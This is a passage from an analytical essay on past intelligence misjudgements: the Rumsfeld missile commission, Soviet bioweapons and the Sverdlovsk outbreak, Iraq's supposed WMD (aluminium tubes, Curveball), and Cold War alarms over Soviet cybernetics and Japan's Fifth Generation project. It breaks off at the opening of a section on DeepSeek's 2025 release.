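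The panel still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of its report, with an introduction saying that some of the faults the panel found, such as mirror-imaging, persist in American assessments.

### From what is likely to what is possible

In 1995 the agencies estimated that no country beyond the five established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach Canada or the contiguous United States within fifteen years. Republicans in Congress, who wanted a national missile defence, accused the Clinton administration of distorting the intelligence. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, reviewed the estimate and found faulty methods but no political bias. Congress then turned to an independent commission under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Defense Secretary in the 1970s.

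The Rumsfeld Commission's members disagreed more among themselves than Team B's had. They included Paul Wolfowitz, who had served on Team B, but also Richard Garwin, a physicist who doubted that missile defence would work. The commission started in January 1998 and learned little at first. In February its members complained to George Tenet, the CIA director, and got much better access to secrets and staff. The members were frustrated that analysts were unwilling to speculate beyond the evidence.

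The agencies had concentrated on what countries were doing, but the commission asked what a determined government could do. Its members asked engineers at Boeing and Lockheed Martin, for instance, how someone might develop a long-range missile from the Scud, a short-range Soviet design that many countries owned. In July 1998 they reported unanimously that North Korea and Iran could each have a missile able to strike the United States within five years of deciding to build one, and Iraq within ten. They added that Washington might get little or no warning.

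This was useful for planning. If a defence takes eight years to build and a missile takes five, a government that starts its defence when its enemy starts the missile will be three years late, and one that waits for proof of a finished missile will be eight years late. But the commission did not say how likely such missiles were. The chance of a North Korean missile by 2003 was the chance that the government decided to build one at once, multiplied by the chance that its engineers then succeeded in five years. If those chances were 50% and 20%, the chance of a missile was 10%. The word "could" is consistent with a 10% or a 90% chance, and a reader who ignored it would be left with a worst-case estimate.

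On 31 August, less than seven weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket to try to put a satellite into orbit. American analysts had expected a two-stage test. The third stage failed, but supporters of the commission felt vindicated, and they were partly right, because North Korea had got further than the agencies realised.

The five-year warning looks less accurate over a longer period. North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, nineteen years after the report. Iran put a satellite into orbit in 2009 but had still not fielded an ICBM by 2025. In Iraq, where a mistaken 2002 American estimate had helped make the case for invasion, inspectors found no missile that could come near the United States. The 1995 estimate, which the commission's backers had attacked, was correct for the full fifteen years it covered.

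None of this strictly refutes the commission's forecast, because it counted time only from a government's decision to build the missile. North Korea also suspended long-range tests from 1999 to 2006, after talks with Washington, so its slow progress does not show how fast it could have gone. But a forecast of this form is very hard to prove wrong, because if no missile appears, the forecasters can always say that nobody had yet decided to build one.

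The report still affected policy. Congress voted in 1999 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty that had limited such defences since 1972. Garwin complained that the commission had never said whether to build a missile defence.

### Choosing the panel and the question

Senators disagreed about whether Team B had been a fair test. Malcolm Wallop thought that experts in a bureaucracy hedge until any outcome seems to confirm what they wrote, and that rival teams would make them take clearer positions. Daniel Patrick Moynihan saw nothing wrong with choosing critics for the team. He argued that the purpose was to learn why earlier estimates had been too low, and that appointing people who had doubted the missile gap would have made equal sense in 1962.

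This is a good defence of Team B's criticism, including its useful attack on mirror-imaging, but a weaker defence of its own estimates. If organisers choose people who already think the threat is worse than the agencies say, the panel will probably conclude that it is, whether or not that is true. An official can therefore learn almost nothing from the panel's conclusion itself, only from the arguments and evidence behind it. Garthoff later wrote that whenever Team B wrongly "corrected" a specific point in the official estimates, it made the danger look greater. A panel of mixed views would have had members with a reason to catch such mistakes, which is why the Senate committee recommended broadly representative panels.

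The Rumsfeld Commission came closer to that standard, and its unanimity meant more because members like Garwin could have dissented. But its mixed membership could not make up for its choice to ask what an enemy could do, which is nearly always more alarming than what the enemy will probably do. Senator Gary Hart had wanted the CIA director to report both a list of what an adversary might do and the director's own best judgement of "what is actually likely to happen".

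## Soviet biological weapons and Iraq: errors in opposite directions

In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and American intelligence agencies detected only part of it. In October 2002 they reported with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, when it had none. The two governments looked similar to outsiders because both had made such weapons in secret, denied it, and restricted access to their laboratories.

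### Weapons work in civilian laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or keep germ weapons, but it has no routine inspections. The United States had renounced its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, which officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry. Biopreparat did make vaccines and other medical products, but its main task was to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons for the Ministry of Defence. The civilian label helped it recruit young biologists and buy foreign equipment without attracting attention.

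Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people. He said some of its factories were meant to make weapons only after an order to mobilise for war. By his account, one of them, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year.

Biological weapons work is very hard to detect from outside because nearly all of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Bacteria multiply, so a state can keep a few vials of seed culture in peacetime instead of a stockpile. A satellite can photograph a plant's buildings, fences and trucks, but not what is in its tanks.

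Purchases are a better clue when they are too large for any civilian use. In early 1995, United Nations inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its small biotechnology industry needed. Later that year, Iraq admitted making germ weapons. Analysts would have learned much less from the same check on the Soviet Union, which could have hidden such quantities in its huge microbiology industry.

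### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. It killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When reports of the outbreak reached the West, American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited.

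The agencies gave their conclusions in March 1980, in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. They thought the disease was probably pulmonary anthrax, which people catch by breathing in spores, and traced it to an accident at the military site. The number of victims suggested to them that the site had held more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required. They considered other explanations, including a botched vaccine test, but found that none fitted, and judged that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

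The committee was right about the programme, but its argument from the number of victims was weak. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths. A laboratory doing purely defensive research might have held that much, so the State Department's caution was reasonable.

The argument continued for more than a decade. Soviet officials presented their account in the United States in 1988, and Meselson was among the American scientists who found it plausible. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, Einsel (1988) told the CIA's deputy director about a public meeting on the Soviet account at the National Academy of Sciences and said more would follow at Johns Hopkins and Harvard.

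After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and a team of Russian and American researchers interviewed survivors and examined health records. They reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not explain why the deaths followed the wind from the site.

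But Sverdlovsk could reveal only an army weapons site that American analysts already suspected. They learned almost nothing from it about the civilian institutes.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He told British intelligence that civilian institutes were developing weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague, and that the programme was far larger than Western governments had believed. Britain and the United States protested privately. Hoffman (2010), a journalist who obtained internal Kremlin documents, found that Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while rebuffing the protests.

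In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw things that were hard to explain as civilian research, such as a chamber apparently built for explosive tests, but their hosts evaded questions and kept them out of some areas. Alibek, who had helped manage the deception, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the whole organisation, including the factories that Pasechnik had known less about. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

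Pasechnik and Alibek had held different jobs and left three years apart, so their agreement on the main facts was strong evidence. But some of their other claims, such as Alibek's that Soviet scientists had tried to combine smallpox with Ebola, remain unconfirmed.

Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme. He believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found old facilities that nobody could have been using for weapons. So some in Moscow had justified the Soviet programme partly by a mistaken belief about the United States.

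### How 1991 shaped the estimate of 2002

American agencies also underestimated Iraq at first. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. They had also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later declared more than 30,000.

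The agencies learned that Iraq was good at hiding things, and this shaped how they interpreted evidence for the next ten years. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had started. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards a new programme, but by 2002 analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991.

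The agencies set out their views in a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, five months before the American-led invasion. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons, and its head, Charles Duelfer, published the results in 2004. President Bush also appointed the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, to examine the agencies' work. The Arms Control Association reported that the commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. The table draws on the commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), which also summarises Duelfer's findings.

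| Claim in October 2002 | Main evidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme (moderate confidence) | Aluminium tubes | The programme ended in 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons (high confidence) | One source, Curveball | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 and had no mobile laboratories |
| Iraq had chemical weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tonnes, and was making more | Gaps in Iraq's declarations, photographs of trucks | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991, with no credible sign of new production |
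| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN range limit | Technical collection from outside Iraq | Correct |

The group also judged that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. The agencies had mistaken his real interest in such weapons for an existing arsenal.

### Missing tonnes and extra photographs

After 1991 Iraq had to declare all its banned weapons and show what had become of them. Suppose it had made P tonnes of chemical agent, used U tonnes in its war with Iran, and could prove that it had destroyed D tonnes. The unexplained remainder is then

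G = P − U − D

Analysts took the amount of weapons material unaccounted for as a guide to Iraq's hidden stocks. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records, so that amount still included them. In 1998 inspectors found a document suggesting that Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran than they had thought. This increased the amount unaccounted for, although nobody had seen any new weapons.

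Small errors in the totals matter too. Suppose a country says it made 3,000 tonnes, used 2,500 and destroyed 500. If the first two figures can each be wrong by 5%, as much as 275 tonnes (150 + 125) could be unaccounted for even though the country is hiding nothing.

In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tonnes of chemical agent, and could make another 200 from chemicals it had not accounted for. In 2002 they raised the range to between 100 and 500 tonnes, starting at the old maximum, though they admitted to having "little specific information" on the stockpile. They based the new upper limit partly on the size of Iraq's stocks before the Gulf War.

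The analysts' claim that Iraq was making new chemical weapons depended mostly on satellite photographs of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used similar trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, and analysts saw more of them in 2002. But satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had increased. If satellites photograph a depot twice as often, they will record about twice as many truck visits even if nothing has changed. Later reviews found that the trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

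### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. Everyone agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them in one.

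The tubes had the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness as the casings of a rocket that Iraq had told inspectors about in 1996. The US Army's rocket specialists, on whom the CIA relied, said they did not know this, although the Energy Department had published the measurements in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

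The tubes would have made poor centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough material for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000. The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for a less precise version.

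Iraq's demand for very precise tubes did seem odd for a rocket programme, since it also accepted cruder ones made in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group attributed the demand largely to fear. Engineers under a demanding boss had tightened the specifications to look as if they were solving the rockets' accuracy problems. Analysts could not have known this before the war, but the precision was no better evidence for centrifuges, which needed even tighter tolerances.

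When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called that a cover story. The WMD Commission found that the theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts counted evidence both for and against it as support. Team B had reasoned in much the same way about the absence of a Soviet submarine detector.

### Curveball

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. The Americans codenamed him Curveball. The Germans would not let the Americans question him but passed on his statements, and the Pentagon circulated almost 100 reports from him. Partly because of these reports, American intelligence agencies went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it did.

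The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. There were four, but one man had supplied all but three of the reports. The Pentagon had declared one of the other sources a fabricator in May 2002 without withdrawing his report, and another took back his story in 2003. If there is a 40% chance that a man is lying, there is still a 40% chance that a hundred reports from him are worthless. Four independent sources, each with a 40% chance of lying, would all be lying only about 3% of the time (0.4 to the power of 4). Readers of the estimate would have thought the claim rested on something like four independent sources, when it rested mostly on one man.

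In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trucks used. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure put up to fool American satellites. In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it thought much of his story was true. The Pentagon's human intelligence service had not tried to vet him because it thought that was the analysts' job.

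By the end of 2002, some CIA officers strongly doubted Curveball, though witnesses disagree about how far up the agency their warnings went. The warnings did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the project began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons site. American forces also found two trailers, and even with the equipment in hand, experts needed time to determine its purpose. The CIA at first called the trailers probable germ-weapons plants, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

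Curveball's story also affected the chemical estimate. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from the confidence about biological ones. The two estimates therefore supported each other less than they seemed to.

### The question nobody asked

The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons. It mainly criticized analysts for turning that suspicion into a presumption and then requiring proof that Iraq had no weapons. The UN could demand such proof as a condition for lifting sanctions, but the intelligence agencies' job was to judge what was likely.

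In twelve years, analysts produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, to escape sanctions or for any other reason. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise in arguing the other side. By contrast, the 1980 committee on Sverdlovsk considered other explanations before rejecting them.

The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the report gave too little basis for judging whether White House pressure had caused the problem. The commission's evidence suggests that pressure need not be explicit. The Energy Department doubted the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger. Those reports turned out to be based on forged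 documents. The department's analyst at the drafting meetings denied any political pressure, but conceded that the department had not wanted to say before a war that there was no such programme.

Scholars also dispute how much the false estimate contributed to the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, describes one school that gives fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorist links as the main reason, and another that stresses the wish to preserve and extend American dominance.

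### The cheater's dilemma

Saddam had good reasons to prove that his weapons were gone, since sanctions were ruining the economy and an invasion threatened his rule. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains why he found this so difficult. A state that has cheated before can reveal more of what it hid, but each revelation confirms that it lied and suggests that there is more to find. If it keeps denying that it is hiding anything, nobody believes it. Neither choice seemed likely to get the sanctions on Iraq lifted.

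In 1991 Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. When inspections proved tougher than expected, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. In 1995, after Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected, Iraq released a large number of documents. It was now telling more of the truth, but inspectors took the documents as confirmation that it was still concealing weapons, partly because it had released them only after the defection forced it to.

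Braut-Hegghammer also points to principal-agent problems, which arise when a leader depends on subordinates who know more than he does and have their own interests. In a talk on the same research, she described disputes inside the Iraqi state over what to admit and deny. Officials who had learned to lie to protect themselves were poorly suited to carrying out a policy of openness, even when Saddam wanted one.

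The Iraq Survey Group put more weight on bluffing. It concluded that Saddam did not want Iran to know how weak he was, and that even some of his generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The two explanations are compatible, and either would make an Iraq without these weapons behave much like one that was hiding them. Researchers use formal models of preventive war to study when doubts about a rival's weapons lead to an attack.

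### Evidence that could have told them apart

Iraq and the Soviet Union both had reasons for secrecy, denials and obstruction, so analysts could not use these to tell the two cases apart. Past cheating made a hidden programme more likely in both countries, but could not show that one still existed.

Better evidence came from things the suspect government did not control. Soviet officials falsely blamed the outbreak on meat, but they could not change the wind or where people had fallen ill. A map of the victims would have settled the main question in 1979 if outsiders had been able to make one. For the Iraqi tubes, the equivalent evidence was the design of the Italian rocket, which the CIA could have obtained before the war.

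Defectors were valuable when someone could check who they were. Pasechnik had run an institute, and his interviewers could question him in person about its work. Western experts then visited Biopreparat, and Alibek later gave his own account. But the Americans could not confirm that Curveball had held the job he described. They could have insisted on meeting him, or told ministers plainly that the claim about mobile laboratories depended on a source whose background they had not confirmed.

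Inspectors did well on specific claims. After they returned to Iraq in late 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, judged before the invasion that the tubes were probably for rockets. It also recognised the Niger documents as forgeries almost as soon as it received them. Inspections would have been less decisive in the Soviet Union, where the government had not been defeated and did not have to let foreigners in, and the military laboratories stayed closed. Even in Iraq, inspections had limits, because a thorough search can show that a country has no large factories, stockpiles or workforce for weapons but cannot rule out a vial kept in a refrigerator.

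Some people were still not convinced after the war. *Circular Reasoning*, an opinion article in the New York Sun, noted that trucks had driven from Iraq to Syria around the time of the invasion, and that the Iraq Survey Group could not rule out that they carried weapons. The commission had replied that there was almost nothing left to move. That reply would be circular if the only evidence were the failure to find weapons in Iraq. But the group also had captured documents, interviews with weapons scientists and inspections of decayed factories, all of which suggested that Iraq had not made new stocks. Hundreds of old chemical munitions were still unaccounted for, however.

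The commission doubted that more imaginative analysts would have reached the right answer about Iraq, but analysts could have expressed much less confidence and looked harder at evidence against their theory. Several human sources had said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. One source said Iraq would never admit it had none because that would be suicidal in the Middle East. The CIA could not have relied on his word alone, since a Soviet scientist sent to mislead it would also have denied that his country had such weapons. But analysts could have tested the motive he gave against what they knew of Saddam's fear of Iran.

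## American alarm over Soviet cybernetics and Japanese computing

Twice during the Cold War, Americans feared that a rival would overtake them in computing and artificial intelligence. In the early 1960s some CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union might soon run its whole economy by computer. In the early 1980s the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build machines that could reason. Both plans were real, but neither produced what Americans feared.

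### Ford's briefing

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system acts, measures the result and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. Under Stalin, the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science, but after his death Soviet scientists took it up eagerly. Some wanted to treat the economy as one large feedback system, with regional computer centres to collect data and a national network to join them. The Communist Party endorsed cybernetics in its 1961 programme.

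The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). John J. Ford led a CIA task force on the subject. On 15 October 1962 he briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house, until news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president. Ford wrote that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy". He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position.

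On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy of an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics". He thought that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole groups of Soviet industries, and that if Americans kept neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

The president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' work, and Wiesner formed a panel of outside experts. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had already written in a letter of 1 November that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than American corporations were doing in total, and that nobody had worked out how to use the mass of data the Soviets collected. This was a good answer to Ford, who had compared national programmes. The United States had none because its companies were doing the work separately.

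Herbert Simon, an AI researcher who also worked with the panel, recalled that it dismissed the CIA's report as "a fairy story". He joked that the panel had been too honest, because a frightening answer would have brought American AI research years of funding. Experts are more believable when they reject a threat that would have brought them money than when they confirm one. The panel's work ended after President Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, but the CIA kept issuing warnings.

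### What the analysts read and what the Soviets built

The CIA (1964) based its report on Soviet AI research chiefly on what Soviet scientists had published. It judged the work about as advanced as American work and likely to progress at least as fast. Soviet scientists were unusually free to debate whether machines could think, and the CIA took this as a sign that the regime valued the subject highly.

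The analysts had some grounds for this view of Soviet theory. Soviet mathematicians did original work on pattern recognition, including the "method of potential functions", a forerunner of the kernel methods that became standard in machine learning decades later. But journals are weak evidence of whether factories can make reliable computers. On that question, the analysts wrote only that once theories became designs, Soviet engineers "probably will be able to produce the equipment".

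The largest Soviet plan was the Unified Information Network, which was to link computer centres across the country. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counted 350 centres that might join it, up from 240 a year earlier. According to a footnote, the 110 extra centres were "built or identified" during the year, so part of the increase may have come from better intelligence. Analysts of Iraq later made a similar mistake when more satellite coverage showed them more trucks and they inferred more activity. The 1966 report did say that the Soviets were still at an early stage, a caution missing from Schlesinger's letter.

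The table compares four of the American claims with what the Soviet Union had, mostly from Gerovitch's account.

| American claim | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|
| Self-teaching computers might run groups of industries by 1970 (Schlesinger, 1962) | About 800 computers made in 1970, against about 16,000 in the United States |
| Architects were designing the network's Moscow centre for a chosen site (CIA, 1964) | The institute developing the plan had a few rooms and no computer, and got its own building in the mid-1970s |
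| Computer centres would be linked by region by 1967 (CIA, 1965) | The institute got its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local high school; its first "network" joined two machines |
| 350 centres might become nodes (CIA, 1966) | Centres rarely had more than one computer, and no network joined them |

The production figures come from the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), which called the industry "troubled and lagging". Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of computers they made and gave them little reason to service the machines. Customers therefore did their own repairs and often changed the circuits, which meant that programs written for the same model would no longer run. Of about 1,220 installations the CIA knew of, 49% were in scientific institutes and only 14% in government administration, where a planning network would have needed them.

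The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence wrote the 1966 report, and the agency's economists wrote the 1971 memorandum. They had also corrected the bomber forecast by working out how many planes a factory was really making. The scientific analysts had written in 1966 that Soviet weaknesses lay in production rather than know-how, but they expected industry to improve "gradually but certainly" and gave most of their attention to research.

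### Why Moscow never built the network

Bureaucratic resistance also held back the network, and better factories alone would not have overcome it. Gerovitch found that officials saw computerised planning as a threat to their power and delayed it with repeated reviews and reorganisations. The Ministry of Defence was building its own network, which economists asked to share. The ministry replied that it got all the money it wanted and the economists got none, so if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

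Peters (2016) set out to learn what had become of the Soviet "unified information network" after finding a reference to a 1962 CIA report about it. His book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames the network's failure on unregulated competition among Soviet institutions. He contrasts this with the well-managed state subsidies behind ARPANET, the American military research network that went online in 1969 and later grew into the internet.

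Viktor Glushkov, the Ukrainian computer scientist who led the most ambitious version of the Soviet computer network plan, took it to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. *The Soviet InterNyet*, published by the international relations think tank CIRSD, presents his proposal as an answer to ARPANET, although Soviet scientists had been proposing networks since 1959. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were absent. According to Danny Reviews' page on *How Not to Network a Nation*, the plan was left "neither fully rejected nor approved".

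The historian Loren Graham thinks the network never had a chance. In a review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, Graham (2017) argues that rivalry between institutions was built into the Soviet system, because people who could not compete for wealth competed for influence. *How Not to Network a Nation* treats the network as a path the country might have taken. Nobody can settle this, but it affects how harshly to judge the CIA. If Graham is right, an analyst who understood Soviet ministries could have predicted failure without knowing anything about computers. But if the network was a real possibility, as Peters suggests, the analysts' mistake was writing about it too confidently.

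### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented its plans for a "Fifth Generation" of computers at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with many thousands of components. The following year MITI opened a research institute, ICOT, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, which started with about 40 researchers, mostly on loan from electronics companies.

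ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Clara's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find that Anna is Clara's grandparent. Each step in the search is called a logical inference. Many steps don't depend on one another, so ICOT planned to divide them among about 1,000 processors in a "parallel inference machine". It aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 on existing machines. The 1981 plans also included computers that would understand speech and translate between languages with 90% accuracy.

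Early reports put the cost at up to $850 million over ten years, with companies paying about half. The companies never matched the government's money, and MITI spent a little over 50 billion yen, or around $400 million.

By 1992 ICOT had built several prototypes, the largest with 512 processors, and had reached about 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of its target range. It had written an operating system and experimental programs for legal reasoning, genetic analysis and theorem proving. But it had dropped or cut back most of the work on speech and translation. Ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a specialized logic machine, and MITI gave the software away.

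The project also ran into a technical problem. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so ICOT designed a language that commits to a rule once certain conditions hold. This made programs easier to run in parallel, but programmers had to write much of the search themselves, which logic programming was supposed to do for them.

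Fuchi complained in 1992 that outsiders had exaggerated the project's aims and then blamed it for missing them. He had a point about the more excited Western accounts, but the Japanese plans did include the translation target.

### The Western response

*The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, did most to popularise the alarm. It argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth, that Japan could come to dominate the industry that processed it, and that the United States needed a national centre for the technology. Feigenbaum knew the field well, but he had also co-founded companies that sold AI software, so he had an interest in the outcome.

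The fear was more reasonable than it now looks. An earlier MITI project had brought Japanese companies together to improve chip-making, and Japanese companies had then taken most of the early market for a new type of memory chip. In 1982, an observer had reason to wonder whether MITI would do the same for AI.

Four large Western programmes followed.

| Programme | Began | Planned budget | Who paid |
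|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States | 1982–83 | About $50–75 million a year | Member companies |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years | Government £200 million, industry £150 million |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983 | About $600 million over five years | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU over five years | Half the Community, half industry |

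The book cannot have caused all of these programmes, because MCC had been formed and the Alvey committee had reported before it came out. Japan's announcement did matter to Alvey, because the British government set up the committee after a delegation returned from the Tokyo conference. MCC and ESPRIT also had older causes, including Japanese success in chips and, for ESPRIT, Europe's weakness against American companies. The book was more useful to supporters of Strategic Computing, who needed money from Congress. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted a larger programme, and the Japanese project gave the agency a way to win support for it.

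DARPA's plan was at least as ambitious as MITI's. The agency promised a vehicle that could drive itself across open country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The vehicle was eventually able to follow a test road but never came close to meeting its cross-country goals, and DARPA stopped the project at the end of the 1980s.

### Secrecy and published plans

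Secrecy contributed to American alarm over Soviet cybernetics by hiding the shortage of computers and the quarrels between ministries, while Soviet scientists advertised their ambitions. Gerovitch thinks the CIA mistook the scientists' enthusiasm for government policy, an easy mistake when enthusiasts publish and the officials blocking them do not. Visiting the country could help a little. When Wiesner went to the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. American secrecy made the error harder to correct, because the CIA sent its main 1964 report to about a hundred people in government and few outside experts could challenge it.

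Japan published its goals, and ICOT published its results and invited foreign researchers to see them. But in 1981 nobody in Tokyo knew whether parallel inference would work or whether anyone would buy the machines, so openness could not remove the main doubt. It helped later, when outsiders could compare each stage with the plan. Published plans, including China's AI plans, are therefore poor evidence of what a government will have in ten years, although they are good evidence of what it wants.

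### Did the alarms pay for useful research?

A common defence of such alarms is that they lead governments to fund useful research even when the threat is false. Starting in 1963, the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA and founded after Sputnik, funded AI generously. Marvin Minsky of MIT recalled that "there was no way to spend that much money". The agency later built ARPANET. In the 1980s, Strategic Computing supported work on parallel computers, chip design and speech recognition that continued after the programme's vehicle project failed.

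The alarms may not have caused much of this. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed ARPA's early computing grants, had already described a network of "thinking centers" in 1960, and he joined the agency the same month as Ford's briefing. He knew Wiesner and members of the cybernetics panel, so the scare may have helped him, but Gerovitch does not show that it brought him any money. The scare also did some damage by making cybernetics sound communist, which led American funders to neglect it. The case that alarm had an effect is stronger for Strategic Computing, whose supporters used the Japanese project to argue for money.

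The side benefits of the research are also a weaker defence than they seem, because if they cover its cost, the research is worth funding without any foreign threat. Officials could have defended it on its merits and chosen projects for their scientific value. Using a rival's plan to raise the money encouraged them to promise equally dramatic machines, and when those failed to appear, AI research lost support. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply in the late 1980s, including funding for work that had little to do with the missed promises.

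## DeepSeek in 2025: estimating hidden chips, costs and sources

In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised Washington with a model that anyone could download. The company, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, had released a general language model, V3, in December 2024. On 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. CyberScoop reported that the release caused a panic in American markets. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors had heard that DeepSeek trained its model for about $5.6 million, and some concluded that AI companies would soon need far fewer chips.

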